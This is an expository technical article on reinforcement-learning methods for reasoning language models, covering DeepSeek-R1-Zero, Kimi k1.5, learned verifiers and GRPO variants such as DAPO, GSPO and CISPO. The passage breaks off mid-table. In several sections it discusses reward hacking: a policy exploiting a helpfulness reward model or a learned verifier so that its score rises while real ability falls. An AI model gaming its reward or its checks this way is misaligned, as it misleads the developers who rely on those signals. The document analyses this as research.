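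In January 2025, two Chinese companies published papers on how they had trained models with similar scores. Moonshot AI's was the Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025), and DeepSeek's was *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek later revised its paper for *Nature* and added a long supplement. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported from the revised version that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from.

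### R1-Zero

About two-thirds of the $294,000 went on R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Guo and colleagues skipped SFT, so they used a short template to explain the task. It describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons about a user's question and then answers it, putting the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags. They left out advice on how to reason because they wanted to see what the model would develop without it.

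The reward is the sum of two scores, both computed by rules:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{accuracy}}(x,y) + r_{\text{format}}(y)$$

The accuracy score depends on whether the final answer is correct, and the format score on whether the response uses the tags. The two have equal weight, so early in training the model can gain as much from learning to use the tags as from solving the problem. Once all the responses to a question use the tags, they all get the same format score. This score cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group average, so only correctness affects the update.

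The policy wrote 16 responses to each question. The trainer collected 8,192 responses at a time, split them into 16 minibatches and took one step on each, so that each step used 512 responses, or 32 questions' worth. After 10,400 steps, R1-Zero had trained on 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeekMath used more than that in a single pass through its questions, but its responses were far shorter:

| Run | Source of the reward | Rollouts | Longest response, in tokens | Networks during RL |
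|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Preference model | 256,000 | About 1,000 | 4 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Network trained on answer-key labels | 9.2 million per pass | 1,024 | 3 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Checker | 100,000 | 2,048 | 3 |
| R1-Zero | Checker | 5.3 million | 32,768, later 65,536 | 2 |

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem, and reached 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 answers. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%. The pretraining data ran to July 2024, after that year's AIME, and the filter for test questions could miss paraphrased ones. The 2024 Chinese national olympiad is a safer test because it took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it and DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2%.

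A correctness reward can train a policy only if the policy sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 16 responses will be right, which gives GRPO a correct response to reinforce. For a model like CodeT5, which solved about 2% of its programming problems, the chance would be 28%.

The average response grew longer throughout training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" was rare until about step 8,000. The model was not rewarded directly for length or for checking its work, so these habits presumably spread because responses with them were more likely to end in a right answer. Some of the improvement also came from doubling the length limit at step 8,200, when accuracy and response length both jumped.

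The starting model's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues describe the new habits as emerging from reinforcement learning, but they acknowledge that this earlier exposure helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and scored only 46.6% on IFEval. For R1, the model released for general use, DeepSeek brought back SFT and, near the end of training, rewards from preference models.

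### What the checkers compared

*DeepSeek-R1* lists four kinds of reasoning question:

| Type | Questions | What the checker compares |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | The final number, expression or equation with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes | The program's behaviour with what a set of tests expects |
| Science | 22,000 | The chosen option with the correct one, out of four to eight |
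| Logic | 15,000 | The chosen option or number with the correct one |

In mathematics, an answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Guo and colleagues left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. The bug-fixing tasks come from real problem reports on GitHub. The model gets the report and the faulty code, and its corrected version has to pass tests that the original failed. Some of the logic questions are brain teasers from the web, and programs generated others, such as ciphers and arithmetic puzzles.

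The training figures don't quite match the table. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions, counting repeats. The paper describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions, more than twice the number in the table. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger collection.

The science questions have the weakest check because a model can guess the answer. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so about four of its 16 responses earn the full accuracy reward, and GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning they contain. The Kimi Team excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions for this reason, along with proofs. For general questions, they asked a model to guess the answer without reasoning and discarded the question if any of eight guesses was right. That filter would remove a four-option question 90% of the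 time even if the model guessed at random.

### Tests that catch wrong programs

Contest sites publish their problems but often keep the tests secret. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, a similar Japanese site, and made its own tests in three steps:

1. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, writes short Python programs that generate inputs for each problem. The prompt asks for inputs that are large, varied and deliberately awkward, such as a very long string of one repeated letter.
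2. Programs already known to be correct run on these inputs. If they give wrong outputs on a test, the test is invalid and the team removes it.
3. Programs known to be wrong run on the remaining tests, and the team keeps a selection of tests that expose their mistakes.

The large inputs matter because a contest program has to be fast as well as correct. In DeepSeek's example problem, a program must count the substrings of a word that meet certain conditions, and the word can have up to 100,000 letters. A word that long has about five billion substrings. A program that examines each of them gives the right result for short words but runs out of time on the longest ones.

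The paper describes this procedure when discussing the data for R1's supervised stage. It doesn't state outright that the same tests supplied the rewards for R1-Zero, only that the contest problems used for reinforcement learning had comprehensive hidden tests of correctness and speed.

The Kimi Team's procedure was similar but omitted the last step. Their model generated 50 tests per problem, and the team ran ten correct programs on each test. A test was valid if at least seven of the ten programs gave the same result, and a problem entered the training set if at least nine of the programs passed all its valid tests. Of 1,000 contest problems, 323 qualified. These thresholds ensure that the tests accept correct programs but not that they reject wrong ones, the weakness that had worried DeepSeek's programming team in 2024.

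### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping the reward model

Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero without a neural reward model for either final answers or reasoning steps. They argue that policies learn to hack such models in large-scale reinforcement learning, that retraining the models takes a lot of computation, and that using them complicates the training pipeline.

Seven months earlier, DeepSeek had preferred a reward model to raw test results for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Zhu worked on the code tasks for both projects, so the R1 team knew about that comparison. Two differences between the projects could explain the reversal. Some of the earlier test suites had limited coverage, while R1's tests were selected to catch wrong programs and so misjudged fewer of them. R1-Zero also trained for much longer and on longer responses, and Gao and colleagues had found that a learned reward did more damage as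 the policy moved further from its starting point.

For reasoning tasks, the claim that learned reward models are prone to hacking rests on the team's own observation. Guo and colleagues don't show a run in which a policy exploited a reward model for mathematics or code, or describe the exploits. Their supplement does document a case of reward hacking, but with the helpfulness reward model used in the last stage of training R1. That model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions, with DeepSeek-V3 judging which response was better. They plot its score and the policy's accuracy on Codeforces problems over about 700 training steps. The score rises, on an axis from 3 to 5, while accuracy falls. The accuracy axis runs from 28% to 36%, so the loss is at most eight points.

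The plot is good evidence that a policy can lose coding ability while it is trained to maximize a preference score, but it does little to discredit a reward model trained on correctness, because the helpfulness model never learned to judge code. There is also no matching curve for a run without the preference score, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline the score caused.

Older experiments support the claim better. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues and Math-Shepherd's step scorer both learned from answer keys and stopped helping once optimization went far enough. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, treats it as established that learned rewards are eventually overoptimized. It adds that the new mistake in RLVR is to treat the checker as exact.

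*CodeScaler* also provides evidence for learned reward models, since its learned reward did slightly better than tests on the same problems. It is less clear whether that lead would last through a run as long as R1-Zero's.

Shao and colleagues had already retrained DeepSeekMath's reward model to keep up with the policy. The extra compute this takes depends on how often the reward model has to be retrained. R1's helpfulness reward model has the same architecture as R1 and was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. Those 132,000 responses are 2.5% of the 5.3 million used to train R1-Zero, so training a single reward model like this would have added little compute. If DeepSeek had retrained it every 400 steps, as often as it updated R1-Zero's reference model, the number of responses to train on would have risen by 64%. This comparison ignores differences in response length and the compute needed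 to generate the responses. The answer key would have supplied the labels. The objection to retraining is serious if reward models quickly become unreliable as the policy changes, so it depends on the claim about reward hacking.

**Complexity.** R1-Zero used no critic or reward model, so reinforcement learning needed only two networks, the policy and the reference model. But DeepSeek's training system also needed a module to execute code, match answers and check formats. This module uses no GPU memory but is slow, so the engineers ran it while responses were being generated to hide the delay. The system still had to support reward models, because the last stage of R1's training used them.

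DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software-engineering tasks because running the tests takes so long, and R1 improved only slightly on DeepSeek-V3 on these tasks. A learned reward model would have been faster, since a neural network could score the same code in one pass.

Guo and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks that have a reliable rule for scoring answers, and name writing as a task without such a rule. They expect a policy to find more ways to exploit a model-based reward the longer it trains, so they trained R1 with preference rewards for only a few hundred steps.

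### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 is the closest thing to a second trial of DeepSeek's approach from the same month. The Kimi Team first fine-tuned the model on a small set of long, verified solutions, so it is not a replication of R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning then used a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no process reward model and no critic. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME and 96.2% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 77.9% and 95.9% for R1-Zero.

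Its algorithm was not GRPO. In each round, the Kimi Team maximized reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\tau$, using the policy from the start of the round, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, as the reference model. This is RLHF's objective with a reference model that moves, so it has the same kind of exact solution, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ reweighted by reward. Taking logarithms of that solution gives an equation that the ideal policy satisfies for every response:

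$$r(x,y) - \tau \log Z(x) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

They trained the policy to satisfy this equation by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides on $k$ sampled responses. The term $\tau \log Z(x)$ is unknown, but for large $\tau$ it approaches the average reward. If two of eight responses are right, it comes to 0.36 for $\tau = 1$ and 0.26 for $\tau = 10$, and the average reward is 0.25. The Kimi Team found that simply using the sampled average $\bar r$ worked well. The policy then moves in the direction

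$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[(r_j - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x) - \frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

The left-hand term is the policy gradient with a group average as the baseline, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The squared term replaces clipping and pulls the policy back when a response's probability has moved far in either direction since the start of the round. Because the reference model changes every round, the penalty does not limit the total change across rounds.

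Leaving out the critic saved computation, and the Kimi Team also suspected that a critic would do harm. If the model made a mistake partway through a solution, an accurate critic would lower its forecast of the reward, and training would discourage that step. The team wanted the model to make some mistakes and recover from them, so that it would learn to find and correct errors. When only the final answer counts, a response that goes wrong and recovers still earns the full reward.

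They present this as a hypothesis, and the mathematics of baselines counts against it. A critic's forecast serves only as a baseline, so even a perfect forecast leaves the average gradient unchanged. If a mistaken step makes a right answer less likely, a final-answer reward will also discourage that step, averaged over enough samples, because responses containing it will fail more often.

### A penalty for length

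Like R1-Zero, Kimi k1.5 wrote longer and longer responses as training went on, and accuracy improved. The Kimi Team considered some of the added length wasteful and introduced a second rule-based reward to limit it. Each response to a question gets a score based on its length relative to the shortest and longest responses in the group:

$$s_i = 0.5 - \frac{\text{len}_i - \text{len}_{\min}}{\text{len}_{\max} - \text{len}_{\min}}$$

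A right response receives $s_i$, which can be positive or negative. A wrong response receives $s_i$ only if it is negative, and 0 otherwise, so the model can't earn anything by failing quickly. Here is an invented group of four:

| Length in tokens | Answer | $s_i$ | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Right | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2,000 | Wrong | +0.25 | 0 |
| 3,000 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | Wrong | −0.50 | −0.50 |

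The trainer multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. With any weight below 2, the longest correct response still scores above every wrong one. In early experiments the length reward slowed learning at the start of training, so the Kimi Team first trained without it and added it later.

### Learned verifiers inside the answer check

The Kimi Team used fixed rules where they could, such as running tests on code. For mathematics, they trained a neural network to decide whether an answer was right, because the same answer can take many forms. For example, $a^2 - 4$ and $(a+2)(a-2)$ are equal, but a program that compares text would reject one if the answer key contained the other.

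The Kimi Team built two learned verifiers, each trained on about 800,000 examples. Both read the question, the reference answer and the response. The first, modelled on InstructGPT's reward model, outputs a single number. The second writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In manual spot checks, the first was correct about 84.4% of the time and the second 98.5%, so the team used the second for reinforcement learning.

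These networks have a much narrower job than an RLHF reward model because they compare an answer with a known solution and don't have to estimate how good a response is. Guo and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V3 this way when they assembled the 600,000 reasoning examples for R1's supervised training. It compared responses with reference answers on questions that their rules could not grade. A mistake there adds one bad example to a dataset, but a mistake in Kimi k1.5's verifier is riskier because the policy keeps training against the verifier and can learn to reproduce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

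*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rule-based and learned verifiers on mathematics problems. The rules often rejected correct answers, and rejected more of them as the policy became stronger. Learned verifiers were more accurate on a fixed set of responses, but they were easier to hack during reinforcement learning, and the training reward then rose without a matching improvement in the model. This supports DeepSeek's claim about hacking more directly than the Codeforces plot does, though it concerns verifiers that are given the reference answer, not reward models that score responses without one.

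The study recommends using rules where they accept nearly all correct answers and reject nearly all wrong ones, and combining rules with a network elsewhere. It also found that verifiers that only output a score were considerably harder to fool than verifiers that write out their reasoning. The Kimi Team had chosen a verifier that writes out its reasoning because it was 98.5% accurate in spot checks. Spot checks measure accuracy on ordinary responses, not on responses from a policy that has learned to exploit the verifier.

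## Repairs to GRPO since 2025

DeepSeek published GRPO's formula and R1-Zero's scores, but other teams that ran the algorithm on their own models often got worse results. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), most of them at ByteDance, applied GRPO to the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B and reached 30% on the 2024 AIME, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reached with the same model. They suspected that the R1 paper had left out details that matter in long runs. Researchers have since changed nearly every term in GRPO's objective. Simple arithmetic justifies some of these changes, while others rest on experiments, often with a single run per setting.

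### Length and difficulty

GRPO divides each response's update by its length, so a wrong answer with 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that one with 100 tokens gets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that short right answers therefore get the most encouragement per token, while long wrong answers get the least discouragement. Over many updates, wrong answers tend to grow longer.

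Their other objection concerns the division by the group's standard deviation. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction $p$ of the group is right, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

When seven of eight responses are right, the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65 and each right one has +0.38. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero.

To see how much a question counts in total, we can add up the sizes of the advantages in its group. The sum is $2G\sigma$ with the division and $2G\sigma^2$ without it:

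| Right responses out of 8 | Sum with division by σ | Sum without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 or 6 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 or 7 | 5.3 | 1.75 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Evenly split questions still count the most under GRPO, but by a smaller margin than they would without the division by the standard deviation. A question with seven right responses out of eight has 66% of the weight of an evenly split one under GRPO, and 44% without the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, therefore exaggerates in saying that GRPO "nearly whispers" about evenly split questions.

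Whether this weighting is a fault depends on what one wants to maximize. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), earlier work had shown that for large groups GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ on each question instead of $p$. The derivative is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$. An extra percentage point is therefore worth about five times as much on a question that the policy solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time. Favouring hard questions may be defensible, but the derivative is symmetric about $p = 0.5$, so an extra point is worth just as much on a question that the policy already solves 99% of the time.

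Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right":

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\tilde A_i\big)\right], \qquad \tilde A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

Apart from a constant factor, this advantage is the one RLOO had used a year earlier.

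"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward began to level off. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO had about the same accuracy as GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra pretraining in mathematics showed the same pattern.

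Liu and colleagues suggest that the length bias also contributed to R1-Zero's growing responses, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. Their experiments make this plausible but don't show how much the bias contributed, since they used a model several hundred times smaller than R1-Zero, and R1-Zero's accuracy rose along with the length of its responses.

The length bias also predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published objective does not include it. They think programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every training example fills the same fixed context, so the length is constant.

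Removing the divisions also changes the size of the updates, which can confuse comparisons. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that not dividing by $\sigma$ shrinks advantages by nearly a factor of 3 when one response in eight is right, and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. Not dividing by response length enlarges the loss by a factor of 1,000 or more. Liu and colleagues avoid most of that increase by dividing every response's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum length.

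### DAPO

Yu and colleagues made four changes to GRPO and called the result Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO). They also left out the KL penalty. Their reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

**Clipping.** In early runs, the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell quickly. Responses to some questions became nearly identical, so there was little difference within a group to compare. Yu and colleagues attributed this to PPO's upper clip bound. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it stops contributing to the gradient. For a token at 0.9, the bound is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. Likely tokens can therefore approach certainty within one batch, while unlikely ones, which may begin a different line of reasoning,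 rise slowly. In their runs, the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2.

DAPO raises the upper bound and keeps the lower one:

$$\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\; 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\; 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}), \qquad \epsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2,\quad \epsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28$$

The token at 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 in one batch, a tiny difference that compounds over many. If every batch raised the token's probability as far as the bound allows, it would take 22 batches to rise from 1% to 50% under the old bound and 16 under the new one. Yu and colleagues did not widen the lower bound because that would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero, which also reduces variety.

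Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek had addressed the same problem more bluntly by setting $\epsilon$ to 10 when they trained R1. The lower bound is then −9, which has no effect because ratios are always positive, and the upper bound lets a token become up to 11 times as likely. They reported that a narrow range cut off the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse, while too wide a range could make training unstable.

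**Dynamic sampling.** As the policy improves, more questions receive only correct responses and stop contributing to the update. With 16 responses per question, a question that the policy solves 95% of the time produces a group with no wrong answers 44% of the time, and one that it solves 99% of the time does so 85% of the time. With a fixed batch size, the update then depends on fewer questions, and the gradient becomes noisier. DAPO discards every group that is all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling new questions until the batch is full.

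This requires extra rollouts, but Yu and colleagues found that total training time hardly changed, because their system had to wait for the longest responses anyway and the policy needed fewer steps.

**Token-level loss.** DAPO replaces GRPO's average within each response by one average over all tokens in the group:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\big)$$

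In a group with a 100-token right answer and a 1,000-token wrong one, every token now has a weight of 1/1,100 before multiplying by the advantage. This removes the length bias within a group, as Dr. GRPO does, but tokens still count for less in groups with longer responses. DAPO also still divides by the standard deviation. Yu and colleagues had noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish or repetition, which GRPO barely penalized.

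**Overlong responses.** Training has to stop a response at some maximum length, and a response without an answer normally counts as wrong. That punishes sound reasoning that merely ran out of room. Yu and colleagues first left truncated responses out of the loss, and later added a penalty that grows gradually near the limit:

$$r_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

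A right answer of 18,432 tokens gets a penalty of −0.5 and a total reward of 0.5.

Yu and colleagues added the changes one at a time and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 answers per problem:

| Configuration | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + leaving out truncated responses | 36% |
| + higher upper clip bound | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + token-level loss | 42% |
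| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% |
| DeepSeek's run on the same model | 47% |

The full system took half as many training steps as DeepSeek's. The overall gain of 20 points is too large to be chance, but the table is weaker evidence about the individual changes. The AIME has only 30 problems, so one point is about a third of a problem. Each gain also depends on what the team had already added, so dynamic sampling might have done less without the other repairs. Yu and colleagues value the token-level loss for making training more stable rather than for its one-point gain.

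### Questions without a signal

Discarding groups with identical rewards saves computation on questions that the policy has mastered, but it does not help the policy learn to answer questions that it cannot yet solve. If the policy solves a question 1% of the time, all 16 responses fail in 85% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Without a correct response, it can improve on the question only by learning from easier ones.

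*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues separately that advantages are systematically wrong in the groups that remain after those with identical rewards are discarded. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, the true advantage of a wrong response is −0.05. In groups of eight with at least one right response, its average advantage is −0.145 before any division by the standard deviation, so the penalty is nearly three times too large. This calculation is correct, but it leaves out the groups in which every response fails and the advantage is zero. Averaged over all groups, the advantage of a wrong response is −0.044, which is the true value multiplied by a harmless factor of 7/8. Discarding groups that contribute nothing therefore does not change the average direction of the update.

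Several methods give the policy help on questions that it always fails. STaR had done this in 2022 by putting the right answer in the prompt as a hint. Ding (2026), in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, surveys newer versions that supply abstract hints, the start of a reference solution, or advice from a second model. With all of them, the policy may copy the hint into its response. Ding, at Nvidia, puts the help into temporary weights instead:

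1. Sample 16 responses to each question and pick out the questions on which all of them fail.
2. Attach a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, and fine-tune it briefly on reference solutions to those questions. The model's own weights stay frozen.
3. Sample new responses to the same questions with the adapter switched on.
4. Put any correct new responses in the place of failed ones, and record how probable each was under the model with its adapter.
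5. Apply the GRPO update to the model alone, using those recorded probabilities in the ratio $\rho$, and throw the adapter away.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this turned about 43% of the all-wrong groups into groups with at least one right response. Ding trained five pairs of models with and without the adapter for 1,000 steps and compared their best pass@k scores on four benchmarks, for $k$ of 1, 4, 8 and 16. The adapter raised the average score by 3.8 points, and it raised pass@1 on every benchmark, by 1.3 to 4.7 points.

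Five paired runs are more than most papers in this area report. However, the comparison matched training steps, not computation, and the adapter method used extra sampling and fine-tuning. It also learned from reference solutions that were not used to train the other models. Taking the best score from many evaluations inflates both methods' results, though it should not favour either.

Giving more weight to rare successes takes less compute. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantages on hard questions within dynamic sampling, but this still requires at least one correct response.

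Other researchers try to avoid wasted rollouts by choosing questions better. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict how often the current policy will solve each question, and they prefer questions of middling difficulty. The network learns from the results of all earlier questions, so it can predict results for questions the policy has never tried. They matched or exceeded the results of methods like dynamic sampling with up to 69% less rollout computation.

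### From token ratios to response ratios

GRPO took from PPO the ratio $\rho$, which corrects for the difference between the current policy and the older one that wrote the rollouts. For a whole response, an exact correction exists:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\, f(y)\right]$$

The fraction is the product of all the token ratios. Over thousands of tokens that product varies enormously, so PPO and GRPO instead multiply each token's update by that token's own ratio. This approximation works less well when the ratios are noisy.

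They are especially noisy in mixture-of-experts models, where a small router sends each token through only a few of the network's many parts, called experts. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that after a single update to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 10% of the experts that processed a given rollout were different. A token's probability could therefore jump for reasons largely unrelated to its advantage. GRPO trained this model properly only when the team recorded which experts had processed each token and forced the updated model to use the same ones. That takes extra memory and communication, and may limit what the model can learn.

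Their alternative, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), gives the whole response one ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s_i = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\right)^{1/|y_i|}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat A_i,\; \text{clip}(s_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\right]$$

Suppose a right answer has four tokens with ratios of 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, GRPO drops the first token from the update and keeps the other three. GSPO computes $s = 1.08^{1/4} = 1.02$ and keeps all four. A large change in one token's ratio has little effect on the average, so GSPO doesn't need to record the experts.

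The clip range has to be far narrower than PPO's. For a 1,000-token response, $s = 1.001$ means the response has become 2.7 times as likely, and $s = 1.2$ would make it about $10^{79}$ times as likely.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual argument for GSPO, which is that the reward applies to a whole response, so the correction should too. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same kind of Qwen model using GSPO's clipping, with and without multiplying the updates by the ratio $s_i$. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the correction itself contributes little. This makes sense if the clip range is narrow, because any response that survives clipping then has a ratio of almost exactly 1. GSPO's benefit probably comes from choosing which whole responses to leave out of the update.

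*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a single ratio hides differences between tokens and that the narrow clip range can slow learning. The first objection is easy to overrate because a token's ratio measures how much its probability has changed, not how much the token contributed to the answer. GRPO also already gives every token in a response the same advantage.

GSPO also brings back a problem that Dr. GRPO had removed. *HISPO* (2026) writes out GSPO's gradient for a response that escapes clipping:

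$$s_i\,\hat A_i\,\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

The factor $1/|y_i|$ again gives each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token wrong answer.

### Capping the ratio without dropping the token

The Chinese company MiniMax published another answer in June 2025, in its report on the model MiniMax-M1. Its algorithm, CISPO, keeps a separate ratio for each token but never removes a token from the update. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, write its objective as

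$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\epsilon_{\max})\big)\,\hat A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\right]$$

where sg, for stop-gradient, means that the trainer treats the expression as a constant when it differentiates. In GRPO the gradient for an unclipped token is $\rho\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi$, and CISPO's is the same until the ratio reaches $\epsilon_{\max}$. Beyond that point, GRPO's gradient falls to zero, while CISPO's stays at $\epsilon_{\max}\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi$. The table gives the factor on $\nabla\log\pi$ for a token with an advantage of +1, with an invented CISPO cap of 4:

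| Ratio ρ | GRPO, ε = 0.2 | DAPO | R1's setting, ε = 10 | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Under CISPO, a rare token still contributes to the gradient when it suddenly becomes more likely in correct answers. However, the objective doesn't limit how far a token's probability can move within one batch. PPO had introduced clipping to prevent such large changes, so a trainer using CISPO has to rely more on small steps and fresh rollouts.

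### Two programs, two probabilities

At the first update after sampling, $\rho$ often differs from 1, although it should be exactly 1 because the policy has not changed yet. Large training systems generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs do the same calculations in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token under the same weights.

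Rounding matters most in the model's last layer, which produces a score, or logit, for every possible token. Many systems use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. Rounding can change a logit of that size by up to 0.06 and the token's unnormalized probability by about 6%. PPO's clip range is 20%, so rounding errors can take up a good part of it before the policy has learned anything.

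MiniMax identified the last layer as the main source of the mismatch and had both programs compute it with 32-bit numbers. When Khatri and colleagues tested this fix on an 8-billion-parameter model, their estimate of the pass rate that training would eventually approach, based on fitted curves, rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

Khatri and colleagues correct for the mismatch instead of removing it, by putting the probability from the generating program in the denominator of $\rho$. CISPO's capped weight then adjusts for differences between the programs as well as for changes in the policy. They need both adjustments because their generators and trainers run at the same time on different GPUs. The trainers can be up to eight updates ahead of the generators, and the generators switch to new weights in the middle of a response. This setup wastes less time than stopping to wait, and its final pass rate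 was about the same or slightly better.

### Testing the repairs together

Most of these papers compare a new algorithm with GRPO or DAPO in the researchers' own set-up. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare many of the repairs on the same problems. Their baseline was GRPO without a KL penalty and with DAPO's asymmetric clipping. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a reward of +1 or −1, and measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the training set.

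They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve. With $C$ for the computation used so far, $R_0$ for the starting pass rate and $R_C$ for the current one,

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. An algorithm can learn quickly and still have a low ceiling, so a comparison of short runs may pick the wrong algorithm. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

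In a first round, they changed one part of the method at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| GSPO or CISPO instead of DAPO's clipped loss | Much higher ceiling; CISPO slightly ahead late in training |
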